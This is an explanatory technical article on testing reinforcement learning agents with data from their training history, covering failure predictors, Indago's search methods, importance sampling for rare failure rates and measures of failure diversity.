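# Generating test environments for reinforcement learning agents during training

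## What it means to test an agent while it is still learning

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulator, and receives a numerical reward, which is higher the better it does the task. Engineers use it for robot control, automated driving and games. Testers look for situations in which the agent fails, and they normally start after training has ended. For example, *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool of the same name that takes a trained agent as its input.

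Before training ends, the agent passes through a long series of weaker versions, all of which fail in some situations. Training produces these failures anyway, so collecting them takes almost no extra effort. It is far less clear how much they help a tester find faults in the finished agent.

### A car that learns to park

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) uses a simulated car park with 20 spots. The agent controls one car's throttle and steering and must park it in a target spot, facing the right way, without hitting the cars already there. Each attempt is an *episode*, which ends when the car is correctly parked, hits another car, or runs out of time. The last two outcomes each count as a *failure*. The *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that turns the agent's observations into its next throttle and steering values.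 Training adjusts the policy a little at a time so that it earns more reward.

Each episode needs an *environment configuration*, the settings that define the episode. In one of Biagiola and Tonella's examples, the target is spot 20, other cars stand in spots 3, 5, 6, 8 and 13, and the agent's car starts in the middle of the car park with a heading of zero. A configuration consists of 24 numbers: one for the target, one for the heading, twenty zeros and ones for the occupied spots, and two for the starting position. During training, the simulator draws a new configuration at random for every episode so that the agent cannot rely on memorising one layout. A test consists of a configuration and an *oracle*, the check that decides between pass and fail.

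The *training log* lists every training episode with its configuration and outcome. This parking agent's log contains 8,789 episodes. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the policy saved during training, and the *final agent* is the policy at the end of training. The *failure set* of any version is the set of configurations on which it fails.

A log is a weaker record than a set of checkpoints because each configuration normally appears in it only once, with the result for the version of the agent that was driving at the time. Suppose the agent crashed in episode 900 and did well in episode 6,000 on a different layout. A tester cannot tell from the log alone whether the agent had improved or the later layout was easier. With a checkpoint from each episode, the tester could run both versions on both layouts. An agent in training also takes some random actions to discover better ones, and Biagiola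 and Tonella point out that a logged failure may come from one of these exploratory actions and not from the policy.

### Why random tests of a good agent find few failures

The obvious way to test the final agent is to run it on fresh, randomly drawn configurations. If it fails on a share p of all configurations, the first failure takes 1/p runs on average, and the chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-ran logged parking configurations on a final agent and measured a failure rate of about 1.4%. At that rate, a batch of 50 random tests contains no failures about half the time. Their random baseline found an average of 0.5 new failures per 50 runs, close to the 0.7 expected at that rate.

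Consistent success at the end of training is weak evidence that an agent will not fail later. Biagiola and Tonella trained their parking agent until it had succeeded in 100 consecutive episodes, yet it still failed about one in 100 random tests afterwards.

Failures become harder to find by random testing as an agent improves. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) retrained agents until each failed at least once but fewer than 500 times in 100,000 random tests, so the failure rates are low by design. An agent that balances a pole on a cart failed 226 times in 100,000 tests, and random testing needed about 490 runs on average to find its first failure. An agent that drives an underpowered car up a hill failed 56 times, and finding its first failure took about 2,180 runs on average.

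*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives a more extreme case, a simulated humanoid trained to stay on its feet. After roughly 300,000 training episodes, the median of five agents fell once in about 110,000 episodes. A random tester would need about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, which is more than the training took. In general, it takes at least 1/ε episodes to be confident that a failure rate is below ε. A car maker that can tolerate one at-fault crash per 100 million miles would have to drive at least that far to check.

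Weaker versions of the same agent are useful to testers because they fail far more often than the final agent. Testers who use them assume that these failures are related to the final agent's failures.

### A valid test must be solvable

In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) call a test solvable if some sequence of actions from its starting state would pass it. They note that an unsolvable test gives no information about a policy's quality. For example, if another car is already in the target parking spot, every policy fails. A search that rewards failure will tend towards unsolvable tests unless something prevents it.

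Developers can write rules into the generator. In the parking task, the target spot must be free, and the car must not start too far from the parking area or so close to the parked cars that it has no room to manoeuvre. Such rules depend on how well the developer understands the task, so testers also look for direct proof that a test can be passed. Betten and colleagues run each candidate on a group of policies and keep it only if at least one of them passes. Biagiola and Tonella resumed training on the failing configurations their methods had found, and in all three of their tasks the agent learned to pass them.

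One pass proves that a test is solvable, but if every available policy fails, the test may be impossible or just very hard. Betten and colleagues' filter discards both kinds. If an earlier checkpoint passed a configuration that the final agent fails, the configuration is solvable and the final agent has lost an ability it once had. In a simulator with random elements, however, the earlier pass may have been luck. Betten and colleagues avoid this problem by making the random seed part of the test.

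### Three ways of using an unfinished agent

*Log reuse* doesn't change training. After training ends, the tester goes back to the training log. The simplest method is to replay the recorded failures on the final agent. Uesato and colleagues tried this, starting with the most recent failures, and it often beat random testing by a wide margin. With one of their humanoid agents, however, none of the recorded failures made the final agent fall. It had learned to handle those starting postures but still fell from others. A recorded failure that the final agent passes is a *stale failure*. The alternative to replay is to fit a *surrogate* to the log and search for new configurations with a high predicted risk. A surrogate is a learned model that takes little compute to run and predicts from a configuration whether the agent will fail. Biagiola and Tonella's tool Indago works this way, and its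 search can start from *failure seeds*, which are configurations that failed during training.

*Interval testing* alternates between training and testing. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022) describes a version that tests the current policy after every five rollouts (batches of experience gathered between updates). States that expose a bug go into a pool, and as training continues, a growing share of episodes starts from that pool. Recent bugs are chosen more often, but old ones are included so that the policy does not unlearn earlier fixes. Eniser, Isychev and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, applied the same idea to six two-dimensional games. They count as a bug any state in which the policy does worse than it could have, which is a broader definition than a crash. Once a bug has been used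 for training, it is no longer an independent test of the policy that trained on it.

*Continuous generation* has no separate testing phase. A generator builds new training environments around whatever the current policy gets wrong. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), for example, the environment is a codebase. The method plants a bug in working software, weakens the existing tests so that they no longer catch it, and asks a solver agent to fix the bug. When the solver fails, its attempted fix becomes a new buggy codebase for it to repair. The method stops after one such round because further rounds would make the new bugs more likely to overlap with existing ones. The resulting material is fitted to the agent at one point in its training, and it may or may not make a good test suite for a later version.

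### Measuring variety and overlap

The number of failures can be misleading, because twelve crashes into the same neighbouring car may all come from one weakness. Researchers therefore also measure *input diversity*, which is how much the failing configurations differ, and *output diversity*, which is how much the agent's behaviour differs across its failures. In the parking task, this behaviour is the path the car takes.

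Biagiola and Tonella pool the failures found by all competing methods and sort them into k clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around k centres. *Cluster coverage* is the share of clusters that contain at least one failure from a given method. *Normalised entropy* measures how evenly that method's failures spread over the clusters. If pᵢ is the share of the method's failures in cluster i, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, and dividing by log₂ k gives a number between 0 and 1.

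Two methods might each find 12 parking failures that fall into four clusters: crashes to the left of the target, crashes to the right, cars that end up in the spot facing the wrong way, and cars that never get near the spot. If one method's failures split 9/1/1/1 and the other's split 3/3/3/3, both have 100% coverage, even though three quarters of the first method's failures are of one kind. Entropy reflects this difference. For the uneven split, the large cluster contributes 0.75 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.311 and each small one contributes (1/12) × log₂ 12 ≈ 0.299, for a total of 1.208. Dividing by the maximum, log₂ 4 = 2, gives about 0.60. The even split gives exactly 1.

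Both measures depend on k, the number of clusters. In Biagiola and Tonella's parking results, random testing found about one failure per 100 tests and still scored 55% input coverage, which is possible only if there were about two clusters. Biagiola and Tonella chose k with the silhouette coefficient, a score for how well the clusters separate. Xu and colleagues object that any single k can bias a comparison, and report coverage for every k from 2 to 40. Their results on DonkeyCar, a simulated road-driving task, support this objection. When each method tested its highest-ranked configurations, several other methods covered more clusters than DreamTest at small k, but DreamTest covered the most at large k.

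*Learning from the Test* (2026) uses two measures that don't require clustering. It divides the space of starting states into a grid, usually with five intervals per dimension, and counts the cells that contain a bug. It also reports the average distance between all pairs of bugs. A grid suits tasks with a handful of dimensions, but the parking task would have hundreds of millions of cells, and nearly every failure would fall in its own cell. With average distance, two tight clumps of bugs far apart can score as well as an even spread.

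The overlap between the failures of two versions of an agent is the number of configurations on which both fail, divided by the number on which at least one fails. It shows whether the versions fail on the *same* configurations, which variety measures do not. For example, if a checkpoint fails on 8 of 100 layouts, the final agent fails on 5 of the same 100, and 3 failures are shared, there are 8 + 5 − 3 = 10 distinct failures, so the overlap is 3/10, or 0.3. Both versions must run the same batch, because configurations with continuous values almost never recur by chance.

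The overlap can also be low because one version fails on many more layouts than the other. If a much earlier checkpoint fails on 60 of the 100 layouts, including all 5 that the final agent fails on, the overlap is only 5/60, or about 0.08. The share of the final agent's failures that the earlier checkpoint already had (here 5 out of 5) is therefore worth reporting next to the overlap.

### Why pooled failures look varied

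At the start of training, the agent acts more or less at random. Biagiola and Tonella observe that it often fails at this stage regardless of the configuration, so they discard the earliest part of the log. The configurations in which it fails are close to a random sample of everything the generator can produce, and therefore reveal little about the agent's particular weaknesses.

Pooling failures from many checkpoints raises coverage further for purely arithmetic reasons. The pool covers every cluster that any checkpoint covers, so adding a checkpoint can never lower coverage. The pool also contains more failures, which tends to raise coverage. With four equally likely clusters, 3 random failures cover 2.3 clusters on average, and 12 cover 3.9. A final agent with one remaining weakness can thus have a training history full of varied failures. Biagiola and Tonella suggest that Indago's results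 are varied partly because the agent changes during training, but any test of that explanation must first rule out these two effects.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

To show that training-time versions help, a study has to compare them with testing the final agent alone, on an equal *test budget*, the number of simulator runs a method may use. Which runs count toward the budget depends on the practice. Training already produces the log, so for log reuse only the runs that check its proposals count. For interval testing, the runs at every pause count. With 20 checkpoints and 50 tests at each, that makes 1,000 runs, so a method that tests only the final agent should get 1,000 too. In continuous generation, the test runs are part of training, and the natural comparison is an agent trained for the same number of episodes on ordinary random environments.

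Testers also have to run every proposed test on the final agent before counting it as one of that agent's failures. This holds even for methods designed to avoid running the agent. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a genetic algorithm that evolves faulty episodes from training data without executing the policy, and notes that these episodes must still be validated against the policy.

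Xu and colleagues gave every method 50 simulator runs on the final agent and counted only *novel failures*, which are confirmed failures whose configuration does not match any failing configuration in the training log. Two configurations match if all their values agree to four decimal places. Replaying the log therefore scores zero, but a logged failure shifted by a thousandth still counts as novel, so they also cluster the agent's behaviour on the novel failures. Methods given the same number of runs can still take different amounts of time. One of their surrogates takes between 20 minutes and an hour to train, which is worthwhile when each simulator run is slow but may not be when runs are fast.

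Chance also affects the re-runs, because the same configuration can end differently from one run to the next in the humanoid and driving simulators. In those simulators, Biagiola and Tonella ran each configuration ten times and counted a failure only when the agent failed in more than half of the runs. Xu and colleagues ran each test once and acknowledge that this makes their labels and counts noisy.

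## Predicting the final agent's failures from its training history

Methods that learn from an agent's training history go back to Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind. They wanted to find an environment configuration on which the final agent fails, and to estimate how often it fails overall. Finding a failure is not enough to estimate the failure rate, because an agent that crashes once a day and one that crashes once a century can both crash in the same place. They ran experiments in two simulators. In the first, the agent drives a car, the configuration is the shape of the road, and a failure is a collision with a wall. In the second, the agent controls a humanoid, and the configuration is its starting posture. Both kinds of configuration set the conditions at the start of an episode, so we call each one a "start".

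A model needs examples of failures to learn to predict them, but a good agent rarely fails. The median humanoid agent falls about once in 110,000 episodes, so collecting 100 falls would take about 11 million episodes. Its training log already contains many falls by weaker versions of the agent, so Uesato and colleagues train the predictor on data from those versions and then apply it to the final agent.

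### A predictor with two inputs

The failure predictor f(x, θ) estimates the probability that a version of the agent, described by θ, fails from start x. The description can be very simple, such as how far training had gone and how much random noise was being added to the agent's actions. Every training episode supplies one example, consisting of a start, a version, and a pass or a fail, so fitting f is an ordinary classification problem. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) call the fitted function an adversarial value function in a later account of the work, *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*.

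To use f on the final agent, the tester fixes θ at the final agent's value, sets the noise to zero, and varies only x. Without θ, the predictor would have to average over all of training. Suppose a twisted posture made the humanoid fall in 40% of early episodes and in none of the late ones. A predictor given only the posture would predict a rate in between, which is too low for the early agents and too high for the late ones. With θ as an input, it can represent the decline. It can also learn that some falls happen only when the noise is high, which helps with failures caused by exploratory actions.

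However, versions of the agent close to the final one rarely fail, so the predictor has few of their failures to learn from and must extrapolate from weaker versions.

### When weaker versions are informative

Failures during training help predict the final agent's failures only if weaker versions of the agent fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a failure probability f(x, θ) = g(x)h(θ), where g measures how hard a start x is and h measures how prone a version θ is to fail. Training then reduces the probability of failure by the same factor from every start, so the order of the starts from most to least dangerous never changes.

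For example, let g be 1 for an awkward posture and 0.001 for an ordinary one. An early version with h = 0.5 falls from the awkward posture half the time and from the ordinary one once in 2,000 episodes. A final agent with h = 0.0005 falls from the awkward posture once in 2,000 episodes and from the ordinary one once in 2 million. Both fall 1,000 times as often from the awkward posture. A tester can see this in a few thousand episodes with the early version, but would need millions with the final agent.

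The tester does not need to know h for the final agent. If the predictor rates the agent ten times worse than it is, all the predicted scores are ten times too high, but the ranking of the starts stays the same.

Real agents will not fit the product exactly, and a neural network that takes both x and θ can represent more complicated patterns. The search only needs some of the starts with the highest predicted risk to be dangerous for the final agent, but even this can fail. For example, a humanoid might first fall whenever it starts out leaning forward, then learn to correct this by throwing its weight back, and end up falling only when it starts out leaning backward. Most of the failures in its history would then come from forward-leaning starts, which no longer make it fall. The mathematics doesn't rule this out, so support for the assumption has to come from experiments.

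### Searching for a failure

The search takes four steps:

1. Draw a large batch of starts from the generator that training used.
2. Compute f for every start in the batch, with θ set to the final agent.
3. Run the final agent in the simulator from the start with the highest score.
4. Stop if it fails. Otherwise, draw a new batch and repeat.

Only step 3 uses the simulator, and scoring a start takes almost no computation by comparison. Every candidate comes from the ordinary generator, so the search cannot select starts that the generator would never produce, such as a physically impossible posture.

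Suppose 1% of starts are hard, and the agent fails in one of every 100 runs from a hard start and never from the others. A random tester needs 10,000 runs on average to find a failure. A batch of 1,000 candidates contains about ten hard starts, and if the predictor ranks one of them first each time, the average falls to 100 runs. No ranking can do better in this example, because the agent still succeeds in 99% of runs from hard starts.

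Uesato and colleagues trained five agents per task and measured how many episodes it took to reach a first failure. For driving, the median was 5 episodes with the predictor and 1,000 with random testing. For the humanoid, the medians were 33 and 110,000. Kohli and colleagues report that the method finds failures in minutes that would otherwise have taken days to find.

These results are strong evidence that weaker versions of the agent help predict the final agent's failures, at least in these two simulators. They don't show whether the search finds a variety of failures, because the experiment stops at the first one. A search that found the same awkward posture every time would score as well as one that found a different weakness in each run.

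### Estimating how often the agent fails

A tester cannot read the failure rate off such a search, because the search is designed to pick bad starts. *Importance sampling* corrects for this selection. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes how such techniques generate scenarios and use the results to estimate the failure probability. The tester draws starts from a *proposal*, a distribution that favours dangerous ones, and then weights each failure to correct for this bias.

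Let d(x) be the density of starts under the ordinary generator and q(x) the density under the proposal. After n runs, with cᵢ = 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ cᵢ · d(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

If the proposal draws a start ten times as often as the generator would, each failure from that start counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate equals the true failure rate on average, provided that the proposal can draw every start from which the agent can fail.

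Uesato and colleagues use a proposal distribution proportional to √f(x) · d(x). The agent from before has a true failure rate of 1% × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. In this example, the predictor is right about the hard starts but gives the easy ones a risk of 0.0001 when their true risk is zero.

| | Hard starts | Easy starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share under the ordinary generator | 1% | 99% |
| True failure probability | 0.01 | 0 |
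| Predicted failure probability f | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| √f | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Share × √f | 0.001 | 0.0099 |
| Share under the proposal | 9.2% | 90.8% |
| Weight of one failure | 0.109 | 1.09 |

The tester now draws hard starts about 9% of the time and finds a failure about once in 1,090 runs. Each failure is weighted by 0.109, so the estimated failure rate is 0.109/1,090, which matches the true rate of 1 in 10,000. Reaching a standard error of 10% takes about 109,000 runs with the proposal, compared with about a million with random testing.

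To sample from the proposal, the tester draws a start from the ordinary generator and keeps it with probability √f(x). In the example, this keeps 1.09% of the candidates, so each simulator run requires about 92 predictions, which take little compute.

The square root comes from minimising the variance of the estimate. If r(x) is the true failure probability from start x, the average squared contribution of a run is ∫ d(x)² r(x)/q(x) dx. The mean of the estimate does not depend on q, so minimising this integral minimises the variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral is at least (∫ d(x)√r(x) dx)², with equality exactly when q(x) is proportional to √r(x) · d(x). The tester doesn't know r, so it uses f instead.

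Even with a perfect predictor, sampling in proportion to f itself improves on random testing only by skipping the starts that can never cause a failure. If every start carries some risk, however small, the average squared contribution equals the failure rate, just as it does in random testing. The tester sees many more failures, but an occasional failure from a low-risk start carries such a large weight that it cancels the gain.

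The result for the product case, f = g(x)h(θ), also applies to estimation, because √h(θ) is the same for every start and cancels when the proposal is scaled to sum to one. The training history is used only to choose which starts to test, and every failure counted in the estimate comes from a new run of the final agent.

In the experiments, a reliable estimate of the failure rate for driving took about 750 episodes with the predictor and 11,000 without it. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 with the predictor and 510,000 without it. These reductions, about 15-fold and 34-fold, are far smaller than the 200-fold and 3,300-fold reductions in the search for a first failure, because estimating the rate requires continued testing of starts that look safe, which a search can ignore. Even 510,000 random episodes give only a rough estimate. At one fall in 110,000 episodes, they contain between four and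 five falls on average, enough to put the estimate within a factor of three of the true rate about 19 times in 20.

### Choosing among checkpoints

Random testing is a poor way for a developer to choose the safest of many checkpoints for release. Suppose one checkpoint falls once in 20,000 episodes and another once in 100,000. If each is tested on 5,000 random episodes, there is about a three in four chance that neither will fall, and the developer won't be able to tell which is safer.

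Uesato and colleagues compared 50 checkpoints of the humanoid. Random testing could not distinguish between 36 of them, but the importance-sampling estimates gave a ranking. Because the predictor f takes θ as its second input, it can be fitted once and used for every checkpoint by changing θ.

The ranking also showed that later versions of an agent were sometimes less robust than earlier ones, so the last policy isn't automatically the best to release. The humanoid search experiments therefore tested the best-ranked version from each training run instead of the last one. The rate of one fall in 110,000 episodes applies to those versions, and the final policies may have fallen more often.

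Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest estimated failure rate introduces another bias, because that estimate is likely to be too low. If 50 checkpoints had the same true failure rate and each estimate had a standard error of 30% of that rate, the lowest estimate would be only about a third of the true rate. A developer who wants to quote a failure rate for the chosen checkpoint needs to estimate it again with new runs.

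### Why replaying old failures can find nothing

Replay found no falls for one of the humanoids, which is less surprising than it sounds. If an agent falls once in 110,000 episodes and its log contains 300,000 starts, running it again from every start would produce fewer than three falls on average, and none about 7% of the time. This assumes that practising on those starts did not help the agent. If practice did help, the expected number of falls is even lower.

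A training log can hold thousands of falls but hardly any starting states that are still dangerous for the final agent. Replay can only retry starts from the log, whereas the predictor can propose starts that never occurred in training. Suppose a humanoid falls whenever its initial lean exceeds some limit, training raises that limit from 4 degrees to 9.9, and the generator produces leans of up to 10. The final agent can handle nearly all the leans that caused the recorded falls. But those falls still show that risk increases with lean, and a predictor that has learned this will choose the most extreme lean in every batch.

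Replay also distinguishes recorded failures only by age. A fall caused by an unlucky exploratory action barely changes the predictor's estimate if most episodes from similar postures ended well, but replay still uses a simulator run on it.

### If the final agent fails in new ways

The search misses any weakness that never showed up in training, because the starting conditions that would expose it get low scores and the search never runs them.

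Importance sampling offers some protection, depending on how low the scores are. If the agent in the table's example also failed every time from 1 in 10,000 of the starts that the predictor considers easy, its true failure rate would double to 2 in 10,000. Under the proposal, these new failures would occur about once in 10,900 runs. A tester who made 10,000 runs would see about nine of the original failures and have a 40% chance of seeing none of the new ones. Without any new failures in the sample, the estimate would be near 1 in 10,000, half the true rate, and the tester could not detect the error from the data.

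The predictor in this example gave every start a risk score of at least 0.0001. If it had given the new failures a score of 0.00000001, they would turn up about once in 1.1 million runs, and each would carry a weight of 109. Almost every tester would then get an estimate that is half the true rate, and the rare tester who hit such a failure within 10,000 runs would get one more than 50 times too high. The average over all testers would still be exactly right, but if the score were exactly zero, the average would be wrong too.

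Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage and point out that it can ruin an estimate even when the proposal produces plenty of failures. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a two-dimensional test problem with three separate failure regions. A standard adaptive method missed the third, and its estimates were clearly biased.

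The usual safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the starts from the ordinary generator, regardless of the predictor. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10, and a new kind of failure turns up at least a tenth as often as in random testing. A weakness that left no trace in the training history can therefore still take, on average, ten times as many starts to find as it would in random testing.

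### What later work has kept

Later tools for testing reinforcement learning agents kept the predictor and the search. Biagiola and Tonella fit their predictor to configurations and outcomes, without θ. They discard the earliest episodes, but this is only a crude substitute for θ. They also replace the best-of-a-batch step with a search that modifies configurations, and report that it finds more failures than the original method. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) builds on their tool and adds input diversity as a second goal of the search. Xu and colleagues also use the training log, but they include every step of each episode. Their model predicts how an episode would unfold from a given configuration, including the agent's actions, and scores the predicted outcome.

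All three judge a method by the failures it finds and how varied they are. They don't compare methods on failure rate, the other half of the original work. That rate matters for interpreting their results, because a targeted search could find 20 failures whether the agent fails once in 100 episodes or once in a million.

In robotics, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) kept both the predictor and the reweighting and used them to collect training data in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. A small network predicts which scenarios will end in failure, such as a patch of terrain for a four-legged robot or a push against a robot arm. The method then collects more data from the risky scenarios, but still draws a share uniformly so that every scenario remains possible. It approximately corrects for this selection when training the policy. The predictor's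 labels come from the policy being improved, and in tasks with several rounds, new runs supply fresh labels after each update. The predictor therefore needs no θ, but the current policy must fail often enough for the predictor to learn from it.

*BlinkMimic* (2026), a method for training a humanoid to imitate recorded motions, measures failures directly. The policy during training is noisy and runs under randomised conditions, while the deployment policy uses weights averaged over recent training, and the two have different failure statistics. Every 125 training iterations, starting at iteration 1,000, a separate simulator therefore runs the deployment policy through the whole motion library and counts where it fails. Older counts shrink by a factor of 0.7 at each sweep. The resulting map determines where 15% of training episodes begin. A full sweep is practical because the library is finite,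 whereas the humanoid of Uesato and colleagues could begin in any of a continuum of postures, which no sweep could cover completely.

Two recent methods for estimating rare failure rates in language models differ in how they handle the shortage of failures that made weaker versions of the agent necessary. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) vary the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and use the tested model's own mistakes to learn which variants to sample more often. This works when mistakes are concentrated. On one template, about 82% of one model's errors occurred when a particular fraction in the problem was 2/7. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling. But a round of sampling that produces no mistakes leaves the sampling distribution unchanged, and the experiments left out combinations of model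 and template with too few failures to measure. For an agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes, most rounds of a few thousand episodes would produce no failures.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) deliberately create a weaker version of the model by shifting its internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample answers from this altered model and weight each by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered one. The estimates match those of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Because the altered model writes the answers used in the estimate, the calculation needs the probability of every answer under both models. Uesato and colleagues need only the probabilities of the starting conditions, because the final agent plays out every episode used in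 their estimate.

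## Indago and the claim that a changing agent yields varied tests

Uesato and colleagues stopped each search at the first failure. Biagiola and Tonella instead used their tool Indago to generate 100 tests at a time and measured how much the failures differed. They suggested that the failures varied because the agent changes during training, so its recorded failures come from many versions of it.

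### How Indago builds a test

Indago first trains its surrogate, a small neural-network classifier that predicts failure on a scale from 0 to 1. Failures are scarce in the log, so a network trained on the raw data could score well by always predicting a pass. To correct for this, Biagiola and Tonella weight each episode by N/(2n), where N is the total number of episodes and n is the number with the same outcome. Dropping the first 30% of the parking log leaves about 6,150 episodes, 206 of them failures. Each failure therefore has a weight of 14.9 and each pass a weight of 0.52, so failures and passes have equal total weight.

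They tested nine cut-offs, from 5% to 80%, for how much of the early log to discard, along with four network depths. The best classifier came from discarding the first 50% of the log for parking, 30% for driving and 10% for the humanoid.

Even the best classifiers were not very accurate. When the parking classifier predicted a failure, it was right 24% of the time, and it identified 17% of all failures. The figures were 25% and 12% for driving, and 62% and 48% for the humanoid. These figures compare predictions with the outcomes in the log, but Xu and colleagues re-ran logged configurations for the same three tasks and found that some recorded outcomes no longer hold for the final agent. A weak classifier can still guide a search, because the search only requires predicting which changes are likely to make a configuration riskier.

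Indago then searches for a configuration with a high predicted risk, starting either from random configurations or from failure seeds. Biagiola and Tonella tried two search algorithms:

- *Hill climbing* starts from one configuration and makes several altered copies, rejecting changes that break the task's rules. It moves to whichever version the classifier scores highest and repeats the process until time runs out.
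- *Genetic search* works on a population of configurations. In each round it picks high-scoring parents, sometimes swaps parts between them, alters the offspring and keeps the best of both generations. It also replaces the weakest members with fresh seeds.

Each search lasts 5 seconds for the parking and humanoid tasks, and 30 seconds for driving. It returns only its highest-scoring configuration, so 100 tests require 100 searches.

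Indago can choose which parameter to alter either at random or by *saliency*, the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to each input. With saliency, it changes the parameter with the largest gradient, in the direction that raises the predicted risk. For example, if that parameter is the car's heading and its gradient is positive, Indago increases the heading.

Biagiola and Tonella give an example of why a stale failure can still be a useful seed. Suppose the agent failed earlier in training on a layout with another car right beside the target spot, but the final agent can handle it. If Indago rotates the starting heading by 180 degrees, the agent also has to turn the car around to park, and it may fail again.

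The simulator comes in only at the end, when the final agent attempts all 100 proposed configurations and the tester counts the failures.

### The three agents

Biagiola and Tonella tested the parking agent, a humanoid and a driving agent. The humanoid has to walk for 300 time steps without falling. Its configuration consists of 24 joint positions and rotations and 23 velocities, each within 0.03 of a standard starting value.

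The driving agent steers by camera in the DonkeyCar simulator and fails if it leaves the road. Each track's configuration is a list of 12 building instructions, such as "straight for two units". A valid track cannot cross itself and must have at least three curves, one of which turns at least 120 degrees. The curve requirements make failures easier to find. Without them, hill climbing from random seeds with random alterations found one failure instead of three, and genetic search found three instead of six.

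Indago has eight versions, which combine two search algorithms, two kinds of seed and two ways of choosing alterations. Biagiola and Tonella compared them with random testing and with *sampling*, the best-of-a-batch search from 2018, which used the same classifier as Indago. They generated 100 configurations per task with each method and repeated the whole experiment ten times.

### More failures or more varied failures

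The table gives averages for the two baselines and for Indago's two searches that use failure seeds and saliency. Entropy is normalised and measures how evenly failures spread over clusters.

| | Random | Sampling | Hill climbing | Genetic search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parking: failures per 100 tests | 1 | 13 | 13 | 27 |
| Parking: input entropy | 18% | 0% | 93% | 2% |
| Parking: output entropy | 12% | 23% | 59% | 29% |
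| Humanoid: failures per 100 tests | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Humanoid: input entropy | 0% | 13% | 56% | 25% |
| Humanoid: output entropy | 0% | 0% | 54% | 44% |
| Driving: failures per 100 tests | 1 | 5 | 11 | 42 |
| Driving: input entropy | 0% | 55% | 84% | 98% |
| Driving: output entropy | 0% | 38% | 87% | 13% |

Biagiola and Tonella recommend the hill-climbing version. They report that it finds 50% more failures than sampling, and that these failures are 78% more diverse as inputs and 74% more diverse in the behaviour they cause.

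Averaged over the three tasks, hill climbing finds about nine failures per 100 tests and sampling about six, which is where the 50% comes from. The two methods tied in parking, so the whole gain comes from the humanoid and driving tasks. Biagiola and Tonella attribute the driving gain to the complicated rules for a valid track. Sampling has to generate valid tracks from scratch, whereas hill climbing modifies a track that is already valid.

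The 78% and 74% match the relative differences in average cluster coverage, which is 86% for Indago and 48% for sampling on inputs, and 82% and 47% on outputs. Part of the gap arises because sampling found fewer failures. It found only about one per 100 tests of the humanoid, and a single failure cannot cover two clusters.

The two methods are easiest to compare on Parking, where each found 13 failures. These failures formed two input clusters. Sampling's were all in one cluster, while hill climbing's were split almost evenly between the two. Hill climbing also had higher output entropy, but its lead in output coverage (66% against 41%) was not statistically significant. Hill climbing therefore found more varied parking failures, although its 100% input coverage means only that it reached both clusters, while sampling reached one.

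Failures within a task can differ a good deal. In one parking failure, the car ran out of time before it could line up with the spot, and in another it hit an adjacent car. One humanoid fell after about 70 steps, while another nearly fell at around step 120, recovered, and then fell at around step 200.

Genetic search found far more failures than hill climbing, an average of 24 per 100 tests against nine, but its failures were less varied. In parking, nearly all of them fell into one input cluster. In driving, it produced 42 failures on very different tracks, but the car's paths fell mostly into one output cluster. Biagiola and Tonella put hill climbing's advantage at 60% for input diversity and 80% for output diversity. *The Pursuit of Diversity* repeated the genetic search 50 times and found the same pattern in parking, with a median of 14.5 failures and a median input entropy of zero.

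The difference probably comes from where the searches end. Hill climbing stops at a configuration that scores well compared with its neighbours, so different seeds can end at different configurations. Genetic search combines configurations from across its population and is more likely to reach the one the classifier scores highest overall, which is the same in every search.

All three agents learned to pass the failing configurations once training resumed, so Biagiola and Tonella conclude that the failures are real weaknesses of the agents. They do not report whether the retrained agents could still pass the configurations they had handled before.

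### Does the variety come from the changing agent?

Biagiola and Tonella give two reasons for the variety. The first is that Indago searches locally, so varied starting points lead to varied results. The second is that failure seeds affected "different versions of the agent under test" and therefore "tend to be quite diverse". They inferred the second reason from how training works and did not compare failures from different versions of the agent.

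The closest evidence offered for this claim is an experiment that compared failure seeds with random seeds in four versions of Indago (hill climbing and genetic search, each with and without saliency). With three tasks and five measures, this gave 60 comparisons. Failure seeds were significantly better in 21, random seeds in none, and the other 39 showed no significant difference.

| Comparisons won by failure seeds | Parking | Humanoid | Driving | Total |
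| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of failures | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 12 |
| Diversity (four measures) | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 13 of 48 |

Failure seeds clearly help to find more failures, but the evidence that they increase variety comes almost entirely from the driving task. In the other two tasks, they gave significantly greater diversity in three of 32 comparisons, and chance alone would produce one or two significant differences.

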